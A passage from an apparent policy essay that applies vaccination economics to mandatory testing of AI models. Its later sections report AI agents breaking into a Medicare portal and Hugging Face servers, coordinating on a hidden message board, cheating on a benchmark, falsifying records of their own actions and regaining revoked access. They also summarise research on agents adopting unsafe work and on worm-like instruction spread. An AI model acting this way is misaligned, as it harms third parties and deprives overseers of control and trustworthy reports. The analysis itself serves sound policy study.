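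(Coverage of 89.5 per cent is also slightly higher than the 89.0 per cent that the game gives if everyone has the same average cost. Cojocaru and Bauch found the same effect over a wide range of conditions: a population divided into groups with different beliefs can reach higher voluntary coverage than a uniform one.)

Brito and colleagues accept that free choice falls short of the ideal, which would require compelling some people. In the example, these are the last half per cent of the population, who would bear little burden but would rather free ride. Officials can't easily tell them from people with real objections, since both groups have a reason to claim a heavy burden.

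A tax on going unvaccinated solves this. If the tax is worth between 0.05 and 0.5, every low-cost person prefers the vaccine, even when no risk of infection remains, and every high-cost person prefers to pay the tax. Because people sort themselves by their choices, the government doesn't need to know anybody's costs. It can also return the money to the public. A subsidy for vaccination works the same way. Brito and colleagues add that a government can use the information people reveal by their choices to do even better than the ideal the paper starts from.

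In 1997 the economist Peter Francis showed that a free market in vaccines can be fully efficient, meaning that no policy could do better. In his model people are identical, the vaccine is perfect, people can get it at any time and nobody recovers from the disease. Everyone therefore vaccinates at the same moment, once the infection is common enough, and nobody free rides. Chen and Toxvaerd, who discuss this theorem, show that efficiency can fail when the vaccine is imperfect or when people recover, differ from one another, can vaccinate only at a fixed time, or plan for a limited period. Bauch and Earn's game has recovery and a single chance to vaccinate at birth, which helps explain why it gives a different answer.

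### Where the case against universal compulsion breaks down

Brito and colleagues' reasoning requires a vaccine that protects completely. Two doses of MMR leave about 3 per cent of recipients unprotected, and those people benefit when others are compelled to vaccinate. So do babies too young for the vaccine and patients whose immune systems can't respond to it. These babies and patients couldn't choose to be protected by vaccination, so their lack of protection doesn't show that they accept the risk.

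The result also assumes that people judge the risks correctly. Suppose the vaccine is a thousandth as harmful as the disease but everyone believes it is a tenth as harmful. With an R0 of 10, coverage still settles at 88.9 per cent, and each of the remaining 11.1 per cent has a 10 per cent chance of infection. If one case of the disease counts as a harm of 1, the true average harm is 0.012, twelve times the 0.001 under universal vaccination. Economists who treat the harm people believe in as real will favour free choice, while those who count only actual harm will favour compulsion. The case for counting only actual harm is stronger for childhood vaccines, because parents act on their own beliefs about a disease that their children would catch.

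The argument against universal compulsion is even weaker when applied to AI, because a developer that declines testing leaves most of the risk to others. The outsiders its model may harm are in the same position as the babies, since testing other companies' models doesn't make them immune to harm from this one. If testing works, compelling the last untested developer could help a great many people.

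Brito and colleagues' point about differing costs still applies. A month of testing might be trivial for a company that earns billions but ruinous for a small one, and a law that ignores the difference will impose some costs with little benefit. But a tax on untested models works well only if a few untested models are tolerable, as a few unvaccinated people are once vaccination passes the threshold. If one untested model could cause a catastrophe, the tax would not protect anyone from a rich developer that chose to pay it instead of testing.

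### How much one vaccination is worth to other people

The standard remedy for an externality is a subsidy equal to the benefit that a person's choice gives to others. *Optimal Vaccine Subsidies for Epidemic Diseases* (Goodkin-Gold, Kremer and colleagues) finds that this benefit is largest for diseases with a middling R0. If a disease hardly spreads, vaccinating one more person protects few others. If it spreads extremely fast, vaccinating that person does little for others because they will almost certainly catch it from someone else. Most of the value then goes to the vaccinated person, who needs little encouragement to get vaccinated.

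The vaccination game follows the same pattern. With r at 0.2, the gap in average harm between free choice and ideal coverage is 0.07 at an R0 of 1.1, where nobody vaccinates voluntarily. It peaks at 0.16 at an R0 of 1.25, then shrinks to 0.10 at an R0 of 2 and 0.02 at an R0 of 10. So free choice does not necessarily do the most damage with the most infectious diseases, even though they need the highest coverage.

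Goodkin-Gold and colleagues model a short epidemic in which everyone who gets vaccinated does so on the same day, and people are identical and correctly predict the epidemic's course. They think the most important thing the model leaves out is people avoiding contact when infections rise. They report the same peak at intermediate R0 when people differ in how much the disease would harm them, when people can buy a second form of protection, and in a companion model of a disease that never goes away. This makes the general pattern more credible than any particular size of subsidy. But the pattern depends on people wanting to protect themselves, so it gives no reason to expect a developer to test voluntarily when the danger to outsiders is greatest.

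Their model also shows when partial coverage is nearly useless. If each case would infect more than two others when the vaccine arrives, the first doses each do less good than the next ones, because a small amount of vaccine barely slows an epidemic spreading that fast. At even higher rates of spread, it is most efficient to vaccinate one region completely before starting on another, rather than spread the same number of doses thinly across all regions. Similarly, if a behaviour spread rapidly between AI agents, protecting an entire connected system might do more good than protecting scattered agents in many systems.

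### When a temporary mandate could be enough

An imperfect vaccine can reverse the incentive to free ride. Heal and Kunreuther (2005) found in *The Vaccination Game* that when a vaccine is imperfect, each vaccination may make other people more willing to vaccinate, which can lead to tipping. Augsburger, Galanthay and colleagues (2023) found in *Imperfect vaccine can yield multiple Nash equilibria in vaccination games* that coverage can settle at more than one level when R0 is above about 2.62 and the vaccine is "leaky", meaning that it reduces everybody's risk at each exposure without removing it.

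In an example using their equations, R0 is 10, the vaccine blocks 90 per cent of infections at each exposure, and getting vaccinated is half as bad as catching the disease. Vaccination is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces a person's risk of infection by more than 50 percentage points. If nobody else vaccinates, exposure is so frequent that a vaccinated person still has a 47 per cent chance of eventual infection, against 90 per cent without the vaccine. That reduction of 43 points is too small, so nobody starts. At 80 per cent coverage, exposure is rarer and the vaccine reduces the risk from 79 to 27 per cent, a drop of 52 points, which is just enough to make it worthwhile.

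Coverage therefore falls to zero if it starts below two thirds and rises to 93 per cent if it starts above. A population that begins at zero will stay there, even though everyone would be better off at the higher level. Augsburger and colleagues conclude that lifting coverage above two thirds may require a mandatory policy. People would then vaccinate voluntarily, so the government could in principle repeal the law.

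This is a better argument for compulsion than free riding, because the law moves people to an outcome they would then choose for themselves. However, the example is sensitive to its numbers. If getting vaccinated were two fifths as bad as having the disease, instead of half as bad, people would begin vaccinating without a mandate. The model also assumes that everyone faces the same burdens and knows the risks exactly. In real populations, some people are keener than others, and these early volunteers might take coverage past the threshold without a mandate.

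### What vaccine mandates have achieved

*Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* (Ntais and Talias, 2026) reviews 48 sources and sets out when to use each policy. Subsidies are most suitable when the socially useful choice is costly or hard to reach, and least suitable when the obstacle is mistrust, because a payment may suggest that the vaccine is dangerous. Mandates are easiest to defend when refusal seriously harms others, everyone can get the vaccine, and people with a legitimate reason can claim an exemption. The review does not estimate how much mandates change behaviour.

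*Mandatory Vaccination in Europe* (Vaz et al., 2020) compared 29 countries. Measles vaccination coverage was 3.7 percentage points higher in countries with mandates, and whooping cough coverage was 2.1 points higher. Each extra €500 in the maximum fine was associated with a further 0.8 points of coverage for measles and 1.1 for whooping cough. Measles was 86 per cent less common in countries with mandates, but only in those that allowed no non-medical exemptions. The paper found no significant difference in whooping cough cases.

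A gain of 3.7 points could take a country from 93 per cent coverage past the threshold for herd immunity against measles, which is about 96 per cent with two doses if R0 is 15. It would make little difference to a country at 80 per cent. But a comparison between countries can't show that the mandates caused the gain, because countries that compel vaccination may also have better clinics, better records or more public trust in doctors.

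In 2017, during a large measles outbreak, Italy increased the number of compulsory childhood vaccines from four to ten. Nurseries and preschools had to exclude unvaccinated children, while parents of older children faced fines of €100 to €500. According to Italy's health ministry, coverage with a first dose of measles vaccine at age two rose from 87.3 per cent in 2016 to 91.8 per cent in 2017, 93.2 per cent in 2018 and 94.5 per cent in 2019. The outbreak and the public argument about the law probably persuaded some parents, so we can't attribute the full seven-point rise to the law itself. For older children, the policy resembles the tax that economists recommend, because parents can refuse vaccination and pay, but paying doesn't get an unvaccinated younger child into nursery or preschool.

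A mandate for one vaccine could also make people less willing to have another. *Detrimental effects of introducing partial compulsory vaccination* (Betsch and Böhm, 2016) tested this with 297 participants in a game about fictitious diseases. The first vaccination was compulsory for some players and voluntary for others, and the second was voluntary for everyone. Compulsion made players with a negative attitude to vaccination angrier, and their uptake of the second vaccine was 39 per cent lower as a result. Players with a positive attitude did not react this way.

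Italy's experience suggests that this effect need not dominate in practice. After the 2017 law, coverage rose for the pneumococcal vaccine, which remained voluntary. Parents often get several vaccines at one appointment, so a visit for a required vaccine makes the voluntary ones more convenient. The laboratory game left out this convenience. Something similar could happen with AI. If the law required tests for biological weapons only, some developers might resent it and stop volunteering for other tests, but others might find it easy to let testers who already had access run a few more.

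## Harm from a single model: what coverage achieves without contagion

Most dangers that testers look for before release, such as a model's ability to help someone build a weapon, don't spread from one model to another. Testing can still reduce this kind of harm, but how much each additional test achieves depends on how the risks of separate models combine.

Harm is additive if the total is the sum of the harm each model does. It is weakest-link harm if its likelihood depends on the least protected model available. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, drew the same distinction for public goods. He pointed out that sometimes only the smallest contribution counts, as when each person looks after one link of a chain, whereas economists had usually treated the supply of a public good as the sum of everyone's contributions. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates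 the two cases with a city wall, where the defence may depend on the total work put into the wall or on the height of its lowest point.

### Ten models whose risks add up

Suppose that ten models are in use. Each has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster if untested and a 1 per cent chance if tested, and a disaster from one makes a disaster from another neither more nor less likely. If k of the models have had the test, the chance of at least one disaster is

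1 − 0.98^(10 − k) × 0.99^k.

With no models tested, the probability of at least one disaster is 18.3 per cent. It falls to 14.0 per cent with five tested, 10.5 per cent with nine and 9.6 per cent with all ten. The first test lowers it by 0.83 percentage points and the last by 0.91. The expected number of disasters falls by exactly 0.01 with every test, from 0.20 to 0.10.

So every test helps, but there is no threshold, and after nine tests the tenth model is as dangerous as ever.

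The ten risks may not be independent, because developers use similar methods and data, so their models could share a flaw. In the extreme case, all the untested models would fail in the same circumstances, and testing a model would halve the range of circumstances in which it fails. The chance of at least one disaster would then stay at 2 per cent until the last model was tested, when it would drop to 1 per cent. The expected number of disasters would still fall by 0.01 with each test, because fewer models would fail together. Which figure matters more depends on whether a second disaster would add much to the harm of the first.

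Real models also differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose that one model has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster and the other nine have a 1 per cent chance each, so the expected number of disasters without testing is still 0.20. As before, testing a model halves its risk. Without testing, the chance of at least one disaster is 18.7 per cent. Testing the nine safer models lowers it to 14.9 per cent, while testing only the dangerous one lowers it to 13.7 per cent. Covering that 10 per cent of the models therefore reduces the risk more than covering the other 90 per cent, because the dangerous model accounts for 55 per cent of the expected disasters.

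The high-risk group in Fine and colleagues' example was similar, because vaccinating 8 per cent of the population had the same effect as vaccinating 80 per cent. But vaccinating those people stopped the infection from growing anywhere, while testing the dangerous model doesn't make the other nine any less dangerous.

A regulator should therefore care more about the share of risk it covers than the share of models. The share of risk is harder to measure, since the purpose of the test is to find out how dangerous a model is. In practice the law has to use a stand-in, such as training compute, which is part of Anthropic's proposed definition.

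### When an attacker can choose the model

Suppose the danger comes from one determined attacker who can use any of ten equally capable models. An untested model gives the attacker a 20 per cent chance of success and a tested one gives 10 per cent. The attacker can find out which models are untested and uses one of those. The table compares this case with the additive example and with an infection whose R0 is 4. The infection figures assume a perfect vaccine and use the formula from the vaccination game.

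| Coverage | Additive harm: chance of at least one disaster | Weakest-link harm: attacker's chance of success | Infection: an unvaccinated person's chance of eventually catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.3% | 20% | 75% |
| 50% | 14.0% | 20% | 50% |
| 80% | 11.4% | 20% | 0% |
| 90% | 10.5% | 20% | 0% |
| 100% | 9.6% | 10% | Nobody is unvaccinated |

The threshold for weakest-link harm is 100 per cent, because a single untested model out of ten cancels the effect of testing the other nine. With vaccination, one person left unvaccinated above the herd-immunity threshold does almost no harm.

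Full coverage may also protect less than the table suggests. If the attacker could try all ten tested models, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of giving enough help, the attacker would have a 65 per cent chance of success. With weakest-link harm, adding comparable models raises the risk even if all of them have been tested.

Most misuse probably lies somewhere between the two patterns. Hirshleifer's correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985) gives a formula for such cases. It ranks the contributions x from smallest to largest and attaches a weight w to each:

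X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

If every weight is 1, the total X is the ordinary sum. If the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0, only the smallest contribution counts. If the weights decline gradually, the result is what *Introductions of Invasive Species* (Burnett, 2006) calls a "weaker link" good. A region that does more than its neighbours to keep out invasive species still gains something, but it gains less from each further effort.

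For AI, suppose that half of a 20 per cent risk comes from attackers who would switch to the least protected model, and half from people who misuse whichever of the ten models they already have. Suppose also, as before, that testing a model halves the risk from it. Each of the first nine tests then lowers the total risk by half a percentage point, and the tenth lowers it by 5.5 points, more than the first nine combined.

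### How far misusers switch

Switching is hard to measure. A company that blocks an account can't see what the user does next on a competitor's service. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, has no record of what people do with it on their own machines.

A person who thinks of a fraud while using a chatbot may give up if it refuses to help, but someone who has planned an attack for months will probably switch to another model, which may take only minutes. If the people with the worst intentions are also the most persistent, the weakest-link pattern should fit the most serious misuse best. The additive pattern fits accidents and harm from an agent that misbehaves on its own better, because nobody is choosing between models in those cases.

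There is better evidence that attackers have another model to switch to. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users, and a victim only had to click once. An attacker could therefore have used GLM-5.3 for this task even if every closed model (one available only through a service its developer controls) had refused.

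Lee's result shows what the model can do, but it doesn't show that criminals moved to it after another model refused them. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical software flaws disclosed in October 2026 as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but the number of flaws doesn't show which model an attacker used or whether another model had refused first.

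Without good data on switching between models, a cautious regulator would assume that anyone planning a catastrophe will look for the least protected model. But an untested model that can't help with an attack is no threat, however weak its safeguards, so testing the most capable models could protect the public until a less protected model catches up.

### How long the protection lasts

Suppose every closed frontier model has been tested and the resulting safeguards hold. An attacker who needs a frontier ability must then wait for an open-weight model that has it, and can remove that model's safeguards by retraining it.

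Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates the wait by taking each open-weight model's score on an index of benchmarks and counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. Other flagship models were between 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) and 175 days (Amazon's Ergo) behind at release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

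The gap appears to be longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported this result in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, on 23 October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, so the gap may have narrowed since.

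On these figures, testing only closed models protects against a determined attacker for between two and seven months. If a new ability would give attackers a 1 per cent chance each month of causing a disaster, denying it to them for three months would avoid about 3 percentage points of risk, and denying it for seven months about 7. After that, the danger would be as great as if nobody had tested anything, unless defenders had used the delay to prepare.

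A lag of a few months might help in cybersecurity, because software companies could use the stronger closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything as good. They might have longer than the lag suggests, since Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. But repairs have to reach users quickly because, as the Firefox result shows, a published fix can guide an attacker to the flaw. A few months would help less against a biological weapon, since a new vaccine or treatment usually takes longer than that to develop and distribute.

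Extending mandatory testing to open-weight models would help only if the law covered the best of them. On 3 December, the leading American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If a US mandate covered Ergo but not Kimi, attackers could still use Kimi, the stronger model.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At Services Australia, it found a way to run commands on the server without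 a password, read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file.

The Australian government said the agent had accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, deleted data or kept a way back in. The company later named four Australian agencies that its models had accessed in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*).

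The breach harmed a third party without spreading from one AI system to another. Services Australia had no say in how OpenAI trained or tested its agents, and its portal would have been just as exposed if every other developer had tested its models perfectly. There was also a weakest link among the targets, because the defences that kept the agent out of the institute did not protect Services Australia.

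The agent does not appear to have been a released product. Information Age describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models, and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the incident happened "during internal training and evaluation". An internal agent can share its underlying model with a public product, so the model itself may still have been released. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face also lacked production safeguards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

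Even testing every released model could therefore miss incidents like these. Rules on how developers contain their agents during training and testing would be more relevant, as would a deadline for warning victims. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. Other intruders could have found the same flaw in that time.

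### Why regulation does not need a threshold

An externality can justify regulation whether or not there is a threshold. In the example of ten equal models, suppose a test costs a developer $1 million and lowers the expected number of disasters by 0.01. A disaster would cost each developer $50 million in lost business, whichever model caused it, and would cost outsiders $10 billion. The test is then worth $100 million to outsiders but only $500,000 to the developer, so the developer won't run it.

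These values are the same for the first test and the tenth. When harm is additive, the case for testing a model stays just as strong after others have taken part, unlike the case for one more dose in the vaccination game.

With weakest-link harm, developers have a stronger reason to test voluntarily, provided that everyone else does. If the other nine developers have tested their models, the tenth test lowers the attacker's chance of success by ten percentage points. That reduction is worth $5 million to the tenth developer, who therefore pays for the test even without a law. If even one other developer has not tested, the test does not lower the attacker's chance of success, so the developer declines.

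The economics of public goods supports this. Hirshleifer showed that people undersupply a weakest-link good by much less than an ordinary one. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people choose their contributions in turn, and the results strongly confirmed the prediction that free riding would be lowest for weakest-link goods.

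Varian explains the difference with a model in which party i gains vᵢ if a shared system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort. When the system depends on total effort, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort, and the rest free ride. When it depends on the weakest link, a party gains nothing by doing more than the least careful party and lowers everyone's safety by doing less, so each matches the lowest effort, up to its own limit. Many common levels of effort are stable, and the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the highest stable level. If the parties are identical, that level is also the best for the group.

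Most of the people an AI disaster would harm are outside the group of developers. Ten developers acting perfectly together would count only their own loss of $500 million, when the full loss, including outsiders, is $10.5 billion. If a test cost $6 million instead of $1 million, the tenth developer would decline it even after the other nine had tested, although its test would be worth $1 billion to outsiders. Varian also shows that when costs differ, a weakest-link system tends to become less reliable as more parties join, because the group is more likely to include one with very high costs. Voluntary testing would likewise become less reliable if more developers had comparable models.

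The kind of harm also affects which legal remedy works. In Varian's model, a fine equal to the cost imposed on others is enough when total effort matters. In weakest-link systems, making one party compensate another for any failure does not work in general, because a party that expects full compensation has little reason to make an effort itself. Varian's solution is a standard of due care, under which parties pay for a failure only if their own effort fell short.

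Liability might work better for AI than for Varian's systems, because most victims are outsiders and investigators may be able to tell which model an attacker used. No developer would then want to own the least protected model. But a court can't collect more than a company owns, and some developers are beyond its reach. A testing mandate is closer to Varian's standard of care, since it sets a minimum for every developer it covers. A tax on untested models could work almost as well as a mandate for additive harm, but with weakest-link harm, a single developer that chose to pay the tax instead of testing would undo the protection provided by the others' testing.

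## Harm that spreads from one AI system to another

Some harm from AI agents spreads like an infection, because one agent picks up unsafe behaviour from another and passes it on. A threshold like the one for measles is at least possible for this kind of harm.

### A reproduction number for agents

The simplest formula for this kind of spread is

R = k × p,

where k is the average number of agents that read an affected agent's messages, and p is the chance that a reader both acts on a message and passes it on. The behaviour spreads if R is above 1. Wu and colleagues use a version of this formula that counts readers over the whole time an agent stays affected. An operator who resets affected agents quickly therefore lowers k.

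An agent that hands its work to a single successor has a k of 1, so R can't exceed 1 even if the successor always copies it. If the agent posts on a forum with 50 readers, R exceeds 1 once p exceeds 2 per cent. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, calculate that one compromised agent could start an outbreak through a channel with ten readers, even if every reader ran the frontier model that best resisted planted instructions in a recent benchmark.

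A forum also keeps an agent's messages after the agent stops running, so shutting down the agent does not prevent new readers from finding them. But agents on a forum share readers. If ten agents repeat the same idea to the same 50 readers, they still reach only 50, and the idea spreads more slowly once most readers have seen it. A forum is also a single place that an operator can close.

### What Tencent's experiment measured

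Wu and colleagues, at a security laboratory of the Chinese company Tencent, measured part of p in the experiment mentioned in the opening section. They compared how often agents caused harm on normal tasks with how often agents caused harm after exposure to another agent's unsafe work.

The experiment had 20 scenarios, mostly administrative and technical jobs. In each one, a model with weakened safeguards began a prohibited job and stopped just before the harmful step. The researchers then gave the tested model the record as if it were that model's own earlier work, with the instruction "Continue". They counted harm only if the tested model carried out the prohibited step itself. For comparison, they asked each model directly to do the same harmful thing.

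| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after exposure to unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Qwen carried out most of the harmful requests when asked directly, so its 95 per cent figure is weak evidence that another agent's work influenced it. The GLM-5.3 results are stronger evidence, because that model caused harm after only a fifth of the direct requests but in more than half of the cases where the harmful job was already under way. Testers who made only direct requests would underestimate how easily GLM-5.3 picks up unsafe behaviour.

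Ready-made instructions seem to matter most in spreading harm. Wu and colleagues also gave GLM-5.3-Flash incomplete records. The model caused harm in 6 of the 22 cases where the record included a complete command, and in none of the 38 where the record broke off during the reasoning or ordinary text. DeepSeek caused no harm after incomplete records.

If agents passed on unsafe behaviour as readily as they adopted it in this experiment, even the lowest adoption rate, 40 per cent, would put R above 1 with three readers per agent. But the experiment did not test whether agents pass anything on. The unsafe record also appeared as the agent's own history, which may influence an agent more than a message from an unknown sender. Each model tried each scenario only once, so even a model that did no harm in 20 normal tasks could have a true harm rate of up to about 14 per cent.

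Wu and colleagues separately studied contact between agents. In one widely used set-up for testing coding agents, two supposedly separate containers could exchange information by default, while another set-up blocked this. The researchers supplied the address themselves, so the study showed that a path existed, not that an agent would find it. In 2026, agents at OpenAI found a path on their own.

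### The Hugging Face intrusion

The main independent account of the intrusion is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, and the agents made errors. The agents were powered by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion.

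According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training were given some tasks they could not complete because they could not access the files they needed. On 12 May, one agent left a note asking for a missing file. It left the note on an internal server that agents used to install software. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. By early July, agents had gained administrator access to the server, and their heavy use of it had caused an outage. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the server on 6 July, which erased the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests the next day.

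Those tests launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help on the new server. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents, all meant to be isolated from each other, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

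Most of the discussion was about cheating. The agents soon worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task, but they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained it. They looked for information about the scorer on Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials that it had found on the internet. Early the next day the same agent found a way to read private files on a Hugging Face server. A second agent repeated the result and posted it, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in.

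About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours before it began. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI.

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent decided not to take part. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset, asked the board for consent, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected. Agents could therefore also spread restraint through the board, but they rarely did. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

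Resistance among the agents did not end the outbreak. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of them, including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, and OpenAI linked its own agents to the intrusion a week later. OpenAI could have acted sooner. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious activity to agents using the server as a message board but advised that the test did not need to stop.

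On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator access. No affected agent had to be running at the time. In this respect, the server was more like soil containing tetanus spores than a person with measles, although later agents could leave more material there.

### Contagion, common causes or training

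The 1,200 agents may have behaved alike because they had much in common, rather than because they copied each other. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Many also faced the same obstacle. Before the incident, no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 989 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

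Copies of one model facing the same problem can arrive at the same idea separately. METR found that some agents had started another message board about five hours before the main one, and that the main board's founder did not know about it. Two agents also appear to have invented personal mailboxes independently, several hours apart.

Another explanation is that the research model was still in training when agents used the earlier message board. NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that if a model completed a task in May after using that board, training made it more likely to use a new one later. The July agents may therefore have been inclined to use a message board before any had read a post.

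However, the investigation also found signs of copying. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part in the Hugging Face attack when one of them confirmed the method for reading files. Within hours, over 90 per cent were taking part. Hundreds of agents are unlikely to have independently chosen the same target on the same morning.

A technique for falsifying the record of an agent's actions also spread between agents. On 9 July at least three agents appear to have falsified their records without others copying them. A fourth then posted ready-to-use code with instructions. By the end of the day at least 30 agents had falsified part of their records, and by 13 July at least 96 had. The contrast suggests that sharing the technique mattered more than inventing it, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding about complete commands. But METR's investigators are not sure why the earlier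 discoveries did not spread, and the times they reconstructed may be wrong.

The most plausible account is that common tasks and training made many agents look for help with cheating, and the board then directed them to one target. *Interactive Alignment* similarly suggests that ideas, rather than agents, replicated in the attack. R can't be calculated from METR's counts, because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July and the investigators traced only some of the links between one agent's post and another's action.

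Agents have also set up shared boards outside OpenAI's internal server. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that used a public wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that nobody has explained how they all found the same wiki. He raises the possibility that the model had learned its location in training. Steptoe's *The Agents That Hacked Hugging Face Left Notes for Each Other* reports that in separate tests at the UK AI Security Institute, agents turned a public code repository into a shared message board. Most of those agents ran Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the behaviour is not limited to one company's models.

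### How high the threshold could be

No one has measured a threshold for AI agents, but *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) projects how a self-copying malicious instruction would spread among 40,000 agents built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework. In laboratory trials, between 40 and 84 per cent of attempts to infect an agent succeeded, depending on which model the agent ran. Zhang and colleagues assumed that each infected agent reaches five others per cycle of interaction, so it would infect between 2.0 and 4.2 others per cycle at the start.

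R0 is higher than this because an agent can stay affected for many cycles. If operators clean up 5 per cent of affected agents each cycle, the researchers' equations give an R0 of 21 to 32, higher than that of measles. Faster clean-up lowers R0 greatly. The table applies the critical coverage formula to the projection, treating coverage as the share of agents that a test has made resistant.

| Affected agents cleaned up per cycle | R0 | Coverage needed if the test is perfect | Coverage needed if E = 0.9 |
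|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21 to 32 | 95 to 97% | No coverage is enough |
| 20% | 4.9 to 7.4 | 80 to 86% | 89 to 96% |
| 50% | 1.6 to 2.4 | 37 to 58% | 41 to 64% |

If operators cleaned up affected agents slowly, nearly every agent would have to be resistant to stop the spread, and a test that was 90 per cent effective would not be enough even if the law covered every agent. If operators cleaned up half of the affected agents each cycle, testing could protect the whole population even with a large minority untested.

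The figures for fast clean-up depend heavily on the method of calculation. Zhang and colleagues' equations assume that newly affected agents start infecting others within the same cycle, so each one has to infect fewer agents to produce the same growth. Simple multiplication gives a higher R0. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of clean-up each cycle stays affected for two cycles on average and reaches ten others, which makes R0 between 4.0 and 8.4 and the required coverage 75 to 88 per cent. With 5 per cent clean-up, the same method gives 98 to 99 per cent, close to the figure in the table. The projection therefore supports a very high threshold when clean-up is slow, but how far faster clean-up would lower it is much less certain.

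The projection also assumes that agents mix evenly and all run the same model. Its success rates come from deliberate attacks, with up to three attempts per target. An accidental shortcut might spread less easily, or more easily if it helped agents finish their tasks, as the cheating at OpenAI seemed to do.

Clean-up and isolation don't require a test before release. An operator can reset affected agents, close a message board or cut the connections between agents, and each step protects untested agents too. OpenAI shut down its tests more than three weeks after the first warning about the message board. A rule requiring companies to respond within a day might have done more than extra testing, particularly since the outbreak began during a test.

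### Counting agents instead of developers

In the vaccination argument, coverage must be measured across the population where the infection spreads, which here is running agents. A developer decides whether to submit a model for testing, but every copy of the model benefits from the result, so coverage rises in large steps.

Suppose five developers' models run 50, 25, 15, 6 and 4 per cent of all agents. To reach 95 per cent coverage, the four largest developers would have to take part, and the fifth could stay out. To reach 58 per cent, the two largest would be enough. But if the largest refused, coverage could not rise above 50 per cent.

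The threshold also applies separately to each group of connected agents, as it does to each community in a measles outbreak. A company may run thousands of copies of one model in the same workspace. If that model is untested, coverage inside the workspace is zero, however high it is worldwide. Such a workspace would be a more extreme case of the under-vaccinated cluster in Gaines County.

Protection also fails differently when many agents run the same model. Suppose R0 is 4 and a vaccine works fully in nine people out of ten. If everyone is vaccinated, each case causes 0.4 others on average and the infection dies out. Now suppose that all agents run the same model and a test has a one in ten chance of missing a flaw in it. Nine times in ten, the test catches the flaw and it can't spread. One time in ten, every agent has the flaw and R is 4, as it would be without testing. The vaccine and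 the test are both 90 per cent effective on average, but only the test leaves a 10 per cent chance that an outbreak can grow.

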